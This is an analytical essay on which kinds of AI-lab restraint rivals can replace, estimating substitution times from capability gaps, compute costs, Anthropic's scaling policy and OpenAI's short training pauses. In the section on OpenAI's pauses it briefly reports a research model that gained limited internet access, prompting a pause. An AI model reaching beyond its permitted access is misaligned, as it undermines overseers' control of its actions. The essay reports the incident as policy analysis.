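# Which Kinds of Restraint by an AI Lab Rivals Can Replace: Training, Deployment, Publication and Model Weights

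## What can an AI lab hold back, and when does a rival replace it?

An AI lab is an organisation that trains large AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known Western labs, and Moonshot AI and DeepSeek are two of the Chinese ones. A lab can exercise restraint in four ways. It can decline to train a larger model, decline to deploy a finished model to customers, keep its methods unpublished, or keep a model's weights to itself. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and whoever has them can run the model and alter it.

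Restraint by one lab seldom determines whether the world gets a capability, because several labs work at nearly the same level. Another lab may train a similar model, open a similar service, find the same method or release equally capable weights. Restraint therefore usually only delays a capability, and the length of the delay depends on the user. A programmer who wants a better coding assistant can switch as soon as a competitor offers one. A hospital that isn't allowed to send patient records to an outside company has to wait until somebody releases weights it can run on its own machines.

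### From a training run to a download

A model begins with a base training run, which researchers also call pretraining. The lab feeds a neural network an enormous quantity of text and keeps adjusting the weights so that the network predicts the next piece of text a little better. What comes out is a base model, which can continue a text fluently but makes a poor assistant. Researchers judge it by its pretraining loss, roughly the size of its errors on text from outside the training data. Lower is better. (Perplexity is the same measure on a different scale.)

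The next stage, post-training, turns a base model into a useful product. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and the training strengthens whatever earned a good score. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), credits this stage with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and honest assistants. Several products can be built from one base model. AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* tries to reconstruct how OpenAI's models are related, which the company keeps secret. By its account, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5 are base models, and around 2023 or 2024 OpenAI began giving base models extra training, partly on problems that a computer can grade. That training produced the "reasoning" models o1-preview and o1.

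Post-training alone can add a great deal of capability, which matters for a lab that decides against a larger base run. GPT-4o and OpenAI's later model o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 for capability and o3 scored 149 (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). The scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results on many tests into a single number. GPT-4.5 had a clearly better base than o3, with a loss of 0.876 against 0.902, but scored only 137, according to a Chinese account of the same charts (机器之心, 2026, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*).

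A lab that stops improving its base models can probably still make progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studies open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. He estimates that at a fixed base-model quality, their ECI scores rose about 52% as fast as the best open-weight scores did overall, with an uncertainty range of 35% to 75%. Ivanov is unsure that the figure carries over to the leading labs, whose models are closed (outsiders can use them only through the developer's own service), but it would be odd if it were near zero there, given GPT-4o and o3. Not training a larger model is therefore a weaker restraint than not training at all.

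After post-training, the lab has a finished model that only its own staff can run for a while, a stage called internal use. Anthropic's employees had Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), six weeks before the company launched it on 7 April. Even before launch, staff can use such a model for the lab's own AI research.

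From there a capability can leave the building by several routes, and a lab may open one and keep the others shut:

- **A service.** Customers send requests and get answers, while the model stays on the lab's servers. As Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, point out, the developer can go on charging for use and can maintain safeguards. A lab may also admit only selected users, which is a restricted release.
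- **A paper.** The lab describes how it built the model, and other labs can copy the method without ever touching the model. Pilz and colleagues contrast GPT-2 in 2019, for which OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms, with GPT-4 in 2023, for which it published almost none of this.
- **Downloadable weights.** Meta released those of Llama 2 in July 2023. Pilz and colleagues call this step irreversible, since the developer gives up all control over what people do with the copies.

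Labs hold back evidence of their progress as well as their methods. When the evaluation group METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The stated aim, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". OpenAI, by contrast, published its loss figures on 22 November 2026. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that this "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026).

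What a restraint can do depends mostly on where it falls on this path. If a lab doesn't train a model, there is nothing for its staff to use, its customers to buy or a thief to steal. If it trains the model but withholds the service, the paper or the weights, it still has a working model that could be stolen. Pilz and colleagues name competitors, states and major terrorist groups as possible thieves. The lab can also keep using the model internally. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that a lab may hand its AI research over to a model well before the public sees any version of it, so anyone who waits for the public release to intervene will probably be too late.

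### Delay to the frontier, delay to diffusion

The frontier is the highest level of AI capability any lab has reached at a given time, even if nobody outside that lab can use it. Capability diffusion is the spread of a capability from the lab that first had it to other labs, users and states. Progress at the frontier can slow without diffusion slowing, and vice versa.

Pilz and colleagues have a small formal model that keeps the two apart. Take a developer who spends an amount *i* on computing power for training. Hardware converts the money into a number of operations, *f*ₕ(*i*), and training methods convert the operations into performance *p*:

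*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

As chips get cheaper and methods get better, developers can get more performance from a fixed budget, which Pilz and colleagues call the performance effect. The cost of reaching a given level of performance also falls, which they call the access effect. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

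When a capability requires a certain level of performance, the biggest spender reaches it first. Later a mid-sized company can afford it, and later still an individual can, but by then the biggest spender has moved on to something better. The leader therefore stays ahead even as the capability spreads. The exception is a task with a ceiling, such as reading handwritten digits, where further improvement has no value and the followers eventually catch up.

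Pilz and colleagues first assume that everyone has to train their own model, then relax that assumption. If a developer offers its model as a service or releases the weights, an individual goes from being one of the last to get the capability to one of the first. If the developer withholds both, the individual has to wait until someone else supplies an equivalent or until training one becomes affordable.

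A lab that withholds a finished model from its customers delays diffusion but doesn't directly affect the frontier, which includes unreleased models. Keeping weights closed also delays diffusion, and it can delay the frontier too, since outside researchers might have used the weights to advance it. A decision not to train delays the frontier only if the lab would have set it. If the third-best lab stops training, the frontier stays where the best lab put it. Withholding a method can delay both the frontier and diffusion, since a good method can help a leading rival reach a new level of capability and a small company reach an existing one at lower cost.

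Diffusion also has several kinds of recipient, who want different things from a lab.

Rival labs want methods and outputs. With enough outputs from a stronger model, a lab can train its own model to imitate them, which is called distillation. Ordinary users and firms want an affordable service that works. Attackers want a model that will not refuse them, and having the weights suits them best because they can then train the refusals away. A state can be a rival, a customer or an attacker. Some states buy from the lab, some cannot, and a few have the means to steal from it.

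Even friendly outsiders can get much less access than the lab's staff. *Model access for third-parties*, an essay from the summer of 2026 about outside safety researchers and auditors, gives five reasons. The lab may never release its best model, or release it months late. It may add safeguards to the public version that do not bind employees, set prices or usage limits that outsiders cannot meet, or keep the tools for further training to itself. The essay's guess is that public models will lag the best internal ones by three to six months. Labs can also give some outsiders more access than others. One reader replied with the example of OpenAI, which let METR test its model GPT-5.6 Sol before release without the usual safeguards.

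### Substitution time

Substitution time is the time between the date on which a lab would have supplied something and the date on which someone else supplies an equivalent to the same recipients. It always belongs to a particular capability and a particular recipient. The delay that a restraint causes also depends on how long the lab keeps it up:

*delay = min(date the restraint ends, date the next supplier delivers) − date the lab would have acted*

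The delay lasts until the lab stops holding back or a rival supplies an equivalent, whichever comes first. If a rival already supplies one when the lab decides to hold back, there is no delay.

With a short restraint the rival may not come into it at all. Anthropic put off the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January, as its chief executive Dario Amodei announced in a passage that StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, reproduces. Amodei noted there that the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Suppose that a rival is three months behind. It cannot fill a six-week hole, and the whole six weeks count. Had Anthropic stopped for a year, the rival's three months would have set the figure. (Even the six weeks may overstate the delay to the finished model, because a lab can use the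 interval to find better ways of training, a possibility that Lorica reports from Kaplan's article.)

For a rival to replace what a lab withholds, three conditions have to hold together.

To replace what a lab holds back, a rival needs the computing power, the data and people who know how to run a very large training job. Pilz and colleagues caution that computing power alone does not guarantee a strong model.

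To replace a model that a lab holds back, a rival must be willing to release its own. According to 机器之心, both OpenAI and Anthropic held internal models well ahead of their products at the end of 2026. A rival that keeps an equal model on its own servers and has no plan to sell it gives customers no replacement, although it does keep the frontier where it was.

A rival's substitute must also reach the same recipients. It fails to do so if it is unavailable in their country, costs ten times as much, or has safeguards that block the kind of work they do.

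The answers can differ by months, as an invented example shows. A lab has a finished model that it would have opened to paying customers on 1 March, but it decides never to do so. A rival finishes an equally capable model on 1 April and opens a service on 1 May. A third developer publishes open weights for an equally capable model on 1 September.

| Recipient | Has it if the lab releases | Has it if the lab holds back | Delay |
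|---|---|---|---|
| The lab's own staff | before 1 March | before 1 March | none |
| The rival's researchers | 1 March, as customers | 1 April, from their own model | 31 days |
| A firm that both services accept | 1 March | 1 May | 61 days |
| A firm in a country that only the first lab serves | 1 March | 1 September | 184 days |
| An attacker who can fool both services | 1 March | 1 May | 61 days |
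| An attacker whom both services shut out | 1 September | 1 September | none |
| A state that neither service will sell to | 1 September | 1 September | none |

The frontier does not move in any row. A law-abiding firm waits longest because of the country it is in. The attacker blocked by the services loses no time, because it would have waited for the open weights anyway. If the lab ends its restraint on 1 April, both firms wait 31 days, and the rival's launch in May does not affect either.

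The delay from withholding weights has to be calculated separately. Suppose the lab opens its service on 1 March but keeps the weights closed. If it would otherwise have published them that day, people who need weights wait until 1 September, a delay of 184 days. If it would never have published them, those people get weights on 1 September either way, so the formula has no date to subtract from and the decision to stay closed has delayed nothing. The same test applies to every restraint, since a lab delays nobody by announcing that it will not do something it never intended to do.

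So far the rival's dates have been fixed, but in practice the lab's restraint can change them. A rival that sees customers without a supplier may hurry and bring its launch forward from 1 May to 1 April. Researchers who dislike the lab's caution may also take what they know to the rival; Pilz and colleagues regard job moves as a main way that unpublished improvements spread. But the rival may instead be delayed, because it has no new outputs to distil from, no public demonstration that the thing works, and less fear of falling behind. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, considers an outright pause infeasible but accepts that "being ahead also accelerates the field", which implies that a leader who holds back removes some of that acceleration. If the rival's launch slips to 1 July, the firm that both services accept waits 122 days, compared with 31 days if the rival launches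 on 1 April. That difference comes entirely from the rival's reaction, so its original timetable isn't enough to work out the wait.

### How far behind is the follower?

Nobody can observe when a lab would have acted, so people usually estimate substitution times by starting from the capability gap between a leader and a follower, which can be defined in two ways. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader had the follower's current capabilities. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will need to match the leader's current capabilities.

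*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* estimates both the backward-looking and forward-looking gaps for Kimi-K3, a very large open-weight model that Moonshot AI announced on 16 July 2026. Its provisional ECI score was about 155.5, between those of two OpenAI models, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4-Pro. Their release dates give a backward-looking gap of 4.4 to 5.3 months. Across open-weight models in general, Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026. The target for the forward-looking gap is Mythos Preview, which has an estimated score of 161. At its past rate of improvement, Moonshot would reach that score around 23 December 2026, about 8.6 months after Mythos Preview came out. A trend line through the best Chinese models as a group gives a gap of 11 months.

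The forward figure is larger because it depends on how fast the follower will move from now on, while the backward-looking gap depends on how fast the leader moved in the past. By the essay's estimates, Anthropic was gaining 25 ECI points a year and Moonshot about 14. When the leader is faster, a follower can be five months behind by the backward-looking measure and need much longer to close the distance.

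The forward-looking gap is the closer of the two to substitution time, if it is counted from the day the leader had the capability to offer. Counting from the day of the comparison, when Kimi-K3 was announced, gives only a little over five months to 23 December, because more than three months had already passed. The forward-looking gap is also a forecast, and the essay's own range for Moonshot is 7 to 10.6 months.

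Both gaps depend on what counts as equal. On another index, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, Kimi-K3 trailed by only 1.2 to 1.6 months. More than half of that index consists of agent tasks and short programming problems, which Kimi-K3 was good at. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, it trailed GPT-5.2-Pro, which was seven months old by then. In July, a firm could therefore have treated Kimi-K3 as a substitute in programming, but not in hard mathematics.

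Release dates cause a further error, and it has a definite form. A lab finishes a model, holds it for some time and then releases it. If one compares release dates, then

*apparent gap = true gap + follower's holding time − leader's holding time*

Suppose the leader finishes a model on 1 January and releases it on 1 April, and the follower finishes an equal one on 1 June and releases it on 1 July. The follower was five months behind, but the release dates make it look three months behind. Release dates give the right gap if both labs hold their models for equally long, and understate it if the leader holds its model for longer. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* suggests that more thorough safety testing at American labs might add another month to the real gap. The essay counts its forward-looking gap from 7 April, when Mythos Preview launched, and gets 11 months. Counting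 from 24 February, when Anthropic's staff had the model, would give more than 12. The essay considers the earlier date but doesn't use it, because the staff version may not have been the same model and because nobody outside the labs knows when the other models became available internally.

Trends in a single lab's progress have the same weakness. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss of OpenAI's base models had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the years before. They plotted the models by release date and excluded an unreleased internal model from the fitted line. Some of the speedup could in principle come from the release schedule, if OpenAI held back earlier models for longer than later ones, though a sevenfold change seems a lot to explain that way.

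When a lab does not release a model at all, there is no date to correct. Anthropic's charts of 4 December 2026 include three unreleased internal models, from August, September and November. 机器之心 gives their scores on Anthropic's index as 175.8, 181.8 and 186.3. Fable 5.2, the company's strongest model on sale, scored 179.4. A rival that matched Fable 5.2 that week would have looked level with Anthropic, but it would have been behind Anthropic's September model and nearly seven points behind the November model that Anthropic's staff were using.

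## If one lab stops training larger models, how soon does another train them?

Anthropic argued twice in 2026 that a lab which stops alone mostly gives up its place to a competitor. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk, took effect on 24 February. In the introduction, Anthropic describes one developer pausing to build safety measures while others continue without strong ones, and concludes that the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. *When AI builds itself*, published in June, says more bluntly that a pause by a single lab "would change who the front-runner is".

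Anthropic's main concern in both documents is safety, but the argument contains a claim about delay that can be tested separately. The claim needs four things to be true:

1. At least one rival is level with the lab that stops, or close behind it.
2. That rival has the computing power for the next model.
3. It knows how to build one.
4. It will go ahead even though the other lab has stopped.

If all four hold, the frontier is delayed by the time the nearest rival needs to catch up with the leader, then advances at the rival's pace. Anthropic doesn't estimate that delay in either document. It also has a reason to favor the argument that stopping achieves little, because it wants to keep training.

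The argument replaced Anthropic's earlier commitment, in force until 2026, not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of others from what it recommends to the whole industry. In the post announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) gives further reasons, including that one company alone might be unable to build some of the safeguards planned for later models.

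In an appendix on competitors, Anthropic promises to delay development if it has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. "Highly capable" currently means able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. The delay would last until Anthropic can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic also promises to delay if every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case and Anthropic can't yet match it. If a competitor only adopts a better safeguard, Anthropic promises a serious effort to catch up but not necessarily a delay. It doesn't promise to wait when rivals are close and their safety measures are weak or unknown, which is the most ordinary case. It also doesn't specify how many months count as a significant lead.

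### How close the rivals are

At the end of 2026, the top labs' models were close enough that their order depended on the test. On 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 on its Intelligence Index, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 57, and Google's best model at the time at 50. Three weeks later, all three companies had better models. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored 65 (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*). *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) put Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60 and GPT-6.2 Astra five points above its predecessor, or about 62. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) instead ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology.

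Human voters had trouble telling the labs' models apart even earlier. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists the March ratings from Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one. Anthropic led with 1,503, and xAI, Google and OpenAI were all within 22 points of it. On Arena's chess-style scale, a 22-point lead means winning about 53% of the votes. DeepSeek was 79 points behind, but would still win about 39% of votes against Anthropic. These ratings probably understate the gap on hard tasks, because many everyday questions don't need the better model.

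To get from points to months one needs a scale that rises steadily. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its own version of the ECI has gone up by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a month is worth about 1.2 points. (Scores on Anthropic's version run differently, and the two can't be mixed.) Dividing the distances between labs by that rate gives the following for mid-August 2026:

| Lab | Best model released by 13 August | ECI score | Months behind the top |
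|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 0.7 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 4.6 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 5.4 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 6.3 |

Each score is uncertain by about three points either way, or two and a half months, so we can't tell from them whether Anthropic or OpenAI was ahead. Google was probably closer to the lead than its score implies, because the score is for a model from Flash, its line of smaller models, and Google had not released a larger one since February.

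The lead also changes often. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that it had passed from one model to another 17 times since February 2024, and that the median model led for about seven weeks. Those seven weeks don't measure how long a rival needs, because a lab can replace its own model. OpenAI did this in seven of the twelve changes on Epoch AI's list of record-setters from September 2024 to June 2026, and those seven successors would not have existed if it had stopped.

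What matters for a stop is how long it took a different lab to reach each record. One can work this out from Epoch AI's dated scores:

| Record-setting model | Released | First model from another lab to score as high | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Claude 3 Opus | 352 days |
| o1 | December 2024 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 104 days |
| o3 | April 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 216 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 103 days |
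| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 23 days |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 126 days |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 96 days |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 47 days |

Other labs have matched twelve of the records set since September 2024, seven of which are in the table. The median time to match these twelve was about 104 days.

These waits are rough. xAI's Grok 4 came within 0.15 points of o3 after only 84 days, which is a tie for any practical purpose, but the strict count runs on to 216. Release dates also hide what labs have in the building. When OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro, Anthropic's staff had already had Mythos Preview for nine days. If that early version was as good as the one Anthropic launched in April, then Anthropic had the better model (an estimated 161 against 158.6) before the 96-day wait began. (OpenAI's staff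 presumably had GPT-5.4 Pro before March too.)

So the first premise holds well for the top two or three labs. If the leading lab had stopped in 2025 or 2026, it would have set the frontier back by between a few weeks and half a year, most often three to four months. If any other lab had stopped, it would not have directly set the frontier back. If all the American labs had stopped, the next models would have come from China. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

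### What a follower needs

Being only three months behind helps a rival only if it can afford to train the next larger model. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (April 2026) is about labs that can't easily afford this. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and OpenAI spent even more.

Labs spend most of their computing budget on experiments rather than final training runs. An idea that works on a small model may not work on a large one, and the only sure way to find out is to test it on larger and larger models. MiniMax and Zhipu also spend much more on experiments than on final runs, even though they could in principle rely on richer labs' experiments. Salaries are another expense. A junior researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic earns around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and still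 earns about twice as much after adjusting for prices.

A lab with a tenth of its rivals' computing power could still keep up if it used that power ten times as efficiently. Epoch AI points out that its rivals must not make the same gain, since a method that helps every lab equally leaves the tenfold gap in place. Inventing better methods seems unlikely to favour the smaller lab, because testing them takes computing power, and some inventions, such as the Transformer (the network design behind today's language models), save more at larger scale. Smaller and leading labs can copy each other's methods, and even a lab that understood a new method on the day it came out would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, while the leaders kept advancing. Epoch AI considers distillation (training a model on another model's outputs) the most promising option, and guesses that it can reduce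 the computing power needed several-fold but not tenfold.

Epoch AI therefore concludes that such labs probably can't compete at the frontier, though it doesn't rule out that they could. It says the evidence is patchy, particularly on distillation, where the savings vary widely between tests. The reasoning about one-sided savings seems sound to me whatever the exact figures.

The gap among the leading labs is much smaller than tenfold, and OpenAI and Google have trained one frontier model after another, so the premises about computing power and method are safe to assume for them. It is less clear whether they have chips to spare. Anthropic ran short of chips in the spring of 2026, when its revenue and usage were growing at a rate of 80-fold a year and it had planned for tenfold growth. A rival with the same shortage would have to divert chips from paying customers to start a larger training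 run.

A follower increasingly also needs a strong in-house model to speed up its research. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 of its research employees, and the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic suspects the true figure was somewhat lower. Only a rival with a comparable model gets a comparable boost, and Epoch AI expects this to widen the gap between rich and poor labs over the next few years.

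This assumes that rivals will keep training larger models, and their spending suggests that they will. Anthropic alone had plans in October to spend up to $567 billion on compute (Forlini, 2026), and a company with bills that large needs better products to pay them. Some rivals might still slow down if one lab stopped, which would lengthen the delay.

### Chips and staff that a stop sets free

A stop can also speed up rivals. A lab that trains less needs fewer chips, and if it gives up the ones it no longer needs, others can rent them. Researchers who joined the lab to build the largest models may leave for a lab that is still building them.

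The closest thing to a real case is Colossus 1, a data centre belonging to Elon Musk's AI lab xAI, which SpaceX had acquired. In May 2026 SpaceX leased all of it to Anthropic, which Musk had been calling "evil" three months earlier. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* reports that the data centre had more than 300 megawatts of capacity and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, the chips used for training, and that Anthropic was to have them within the month.

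Under the terms in SpaceX's filing to go public, quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a lower fee in May and June while capacity ramped up, and either side could end the deal on 90 days' notice. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) gives the three-year total in its title. The price also covered some capacity at xAI's newer site, Colossus II. The two companies had changed the terms by October. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic and SpaceX* (2026) cites Anthropic's own filing for the new terms, which were about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery and no right to give notice before January 2027.

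The lease shows that even hostile competitors can transfer a very large block of chips in weeks. It is weak evidence about what happens after a lab stops training larger models, because xAI was still training its next model, Grok 5, at Colossus II. Colossus 1 had more capacity than xAI's customers ever used and was reportedly poorly suited to training, and xAI was reportedly using only 11% of its chips' potential. Anthropic wanted the site for serving customers, so the lease could help Anthropic's training only by freeing chips elsewhere.

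If a lab stopped training, the chips it gave up would probably reach a rival too late to affect the first replacement model. Suppose Anthropic stopped all training in December 2026 and wanted to give up its SpaceX capacity. It could give notice in January and leave by early April. If a rival then took a month to set up on those chips and three months to train, its model would be ready in August, eight months after the stop. A rival equal to Anthropic would have finished a comparable model long before then on the chips it already had, so the extra chips would speed up its next model.

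Anthropic might also keep the chips and use them to serve more customers, since it didn't have enough chips for that in the spring. If it did give them up, most would go back to their owners, because Anthropic owns little of what it uses. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) compares the $482 million that the company spent on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 with $321.4 billion in leases that had been signed but had not begun. The owners of those buildings would want another tenant, and few companies except Anthropic's rivals could fill them.

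### How long a smaller lab takes

A lab with a tenth of the leader's computing power matters little while a rival as large as the leader is three months behind. It matters if all the large labs stop together, because it would then be the next to train a larger model. How long that takes depends on how fast training gets cheaper.

Suppose the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of capability falls by a factor *g* every year. After *t* years it has fallen by *g*ᵗ. A lab with 1/*R* of the leader's computing power can reach the leader's level when *g*ᵗ = *R*, and so

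*t* = ln *R* / ln *g*

| Yearly fall in cost (*g*) | Lab with half the leader's computing power | Lab with a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 8 months | 25 months |
| 16-fold | 3 months | 10 months |
| 60-fold | 2 months | 7 months |

This doesn't contradict Epoch AI's pessimism about the poorer labs. Epoch AI asks whether they can keep up with leaders who are still advancing. The formula gives the time they need to reach a fixed level, which is what they face if the leaders stop.

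The lowest value of *g* comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), who looked only at pretraining and estimated that the computing power needed for a given capability level fell about threefold a year from 2012 to 2023. Fits to models from 2023 to 2025, with post-training included, give 16 for the median capability level and about 60 for a weighted average of the levels. The median deserves more trust because estimates for individual levels range from twofold to nearly 30,000-fold, and a few extreme values can greatly change an average. Leaving out Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, two models that used a lot of computing power for what they could do, lowers the average to 44 and leaves the median at 16.

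Both figures are probably somewhat high. Developers have become better at tuning models to the tests, which makes the newer, cheaper models look stronger than they are. Reasoning models also use more computing power to answer each question, which training costs don't include. A range as wide as 2 to 200 for *g* would be reasonable, and it means a lab with a tenth of the computing power could wait anywhere from five months to more than three years.

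DeepSeek's models provide a rough check. Epoch AI guesses that o1 took about 4 × 10²⁵ operations to train, and estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took a tenth of that. An updated R1 came within a point of o1's ECI score 162 days after o1's release, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which took about as much compute to train as R1, passed it after 286 days. Roughly matching o1 with a tenth of the compute therefore took five to nine months, which implies a *g* of at least 19. But the figure for o1 is speculative, and DeepSeek had o1's example to follow.

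The high estimates of *g* describe labs catching up with models that already exist. Those labs can train on the models' outputs and learn from their success what is worth trying. If the leaders stop before training a model, followers get no such help with it. For a model that nobody has built, a *g* between 3 and 16 seems more reasonable, which means ten months to two years for a lab with a tenth of the computing power.

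Growth in the follower's own computing power shortens these estimates. If that power doubles every year, 2*g* replaces *g* in the formula, so the 25 months at *g* = 3 become 15 and the ten months at *g* = 16 become eight. But a training run takes about three months however little it costs, so a lab can meet the two-month and three-month figures in the table only if it has already started.

A joint stop could therefore delay the frontier several times as long as a stop by one lab. Anthropic takes a similar view in *When AI builds itself*, and would expect to slow down or pause if other labs at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It thinks this would require several well-funded labs in more than one country to stop, each able to check that the others had. Checking is hard because training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and a lab that secretly kept training could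 take the lead.

### Stopping only the larger base models

This section has so far assumed that the lab stops all training. A lab that only stops training larger base models can still improve its existing ones through post-training, as OpenAI did in going from GPT-4o to o3 with about the same pretraining loss.

Let *s* be the lab's speed after such a partial stop, as a share of its old speed, and let the nearest rival be *d* months behind. A capability that the lab would have reached *x* months after the stop now takes it *x*/*s* months, and the rival gets there after *x* + *d*. The frontier's delay at that level is whichever is smaller:

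*delay = min( x(1/s − 1), d )*

Ivanov estimates *s* at about 0.52 for open-weight models. If the rival is three months behind, a capability that was one month away arrives about four weeks late. The delay grows until the rival overtakes, *d*/(1 − *s*) months after the stop, or a little over six months here. After that, the delay stays at three months, the same as for a full stop. If *s* is 0.75, the top of Ivanov's range, the rival takes a year to overtake.

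A lab that bans only larger base models loses its lead more slowly than it would with a full stop, but it also delays progress less over the next few months. In the long run, the ban delays the frontier no more than a full stop would, because the rival's timetable limits the delay in both cases.

### Pioneers and overhang

All of this assumes that the rival was pursuing the same approach. The opposing view is that a pioneer sometimes tries something that others would have left alone for years, and that they then adopt it quickly because they have seen it work. Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect and gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, despite having little public information about it.

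If that is right, the time rivals took to match a model understates how long they would have taken if it had never been built. GPT-4 led for almost a year even though everyone could see what it did, and the other labs might have taken longer without it.

Reasoning models give a rough upper limit on the delay when one lab holds back. The best model scores in Epoch AI's data rose by about six points a year before OpenAI introduced reasoning models, and by 14 a year afterwards. At the slower rate, the best score would have reached o1's around April 2026, about 16 months after o1 came out. If OpenAI had held back, the actual delay would very likely have been shorter, since another lab could have found the method in the meantime.

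The pioneer argument applies much better to new methods than to larger models. Every leading lab already knows that more computing power gives a better base model, so it doesn't need a competitor to show it this. And o1 was apparently developed from an existing base model, so a lab that had given up training larger base models could still have made it.

A different objection is that a lab can make up for a stop later. While it waits, it collects more chips and learns more efficient methods, so it can make a larger jump when it resumes. People call this unused capacity an overhang. If the lab's stock of chips doubles in a year and training the same model comes to need a third as much computation, then after a one-year stop it can do a run that is effectively six times larger than the one it gave up. In the extreme case, the lab catches up to where it would have been without the stop, and only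 the models it would have built in the meantime are delayed.

Some of this would surely happen. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Anthropic's longer-term commitments for computing rise from $29.2 billion in 2027 to $44.4 billion in 2028, so its capacity would keep growing through a stop unless it cancelled contracts. But a lab can't save up unused computing time. Only the larger stock of chips and the better methods carry over, and the methods won't improve much if the stop covers experiments as well as final training runs. A lab that skips a generation also has to get a far larger run to work without having learnt from the one it skipped.

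Overhang is most plausible when one lab delays its base runs but keeps experimenting, while its rivals keep finding methods it can copy. It is least plausible when every lab stops all training and research, because only chip makers are then still making training cheaper.

### OpenAI's two short pauses

OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause of part of its reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company also paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

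Neither pause was long enough to show whether rivals replace a lab that stops. The frontier rises by 14 ECI points a year, or about half a point in two weeks, and the error on a single model's score is about six times as large as that two-week change. If training a model takes three months, any model a competitor released during those weeks was already in training before OpenAI paused. There was also no time for OpenAI to give up leases or for a rival to fill the space. A test would require a leading lab to stop for longer than the three and a half months another lab has typically taken to catch up, but OpenAI was selling a new model, GPT-6.2 Astra, by mid-November.

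## If a lab does not release a finished model, how soon can users get an equal one elsewhere?

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model yet, and kept it off general sale. The model was unusually good at finding flaws in software and turning them into working attacks. Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic feared it would make large AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year. Anthropic gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase among the launch partners, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software received access. The price was $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) that a user sent and $125 per million that the model wrote, and Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in credits to cover it.

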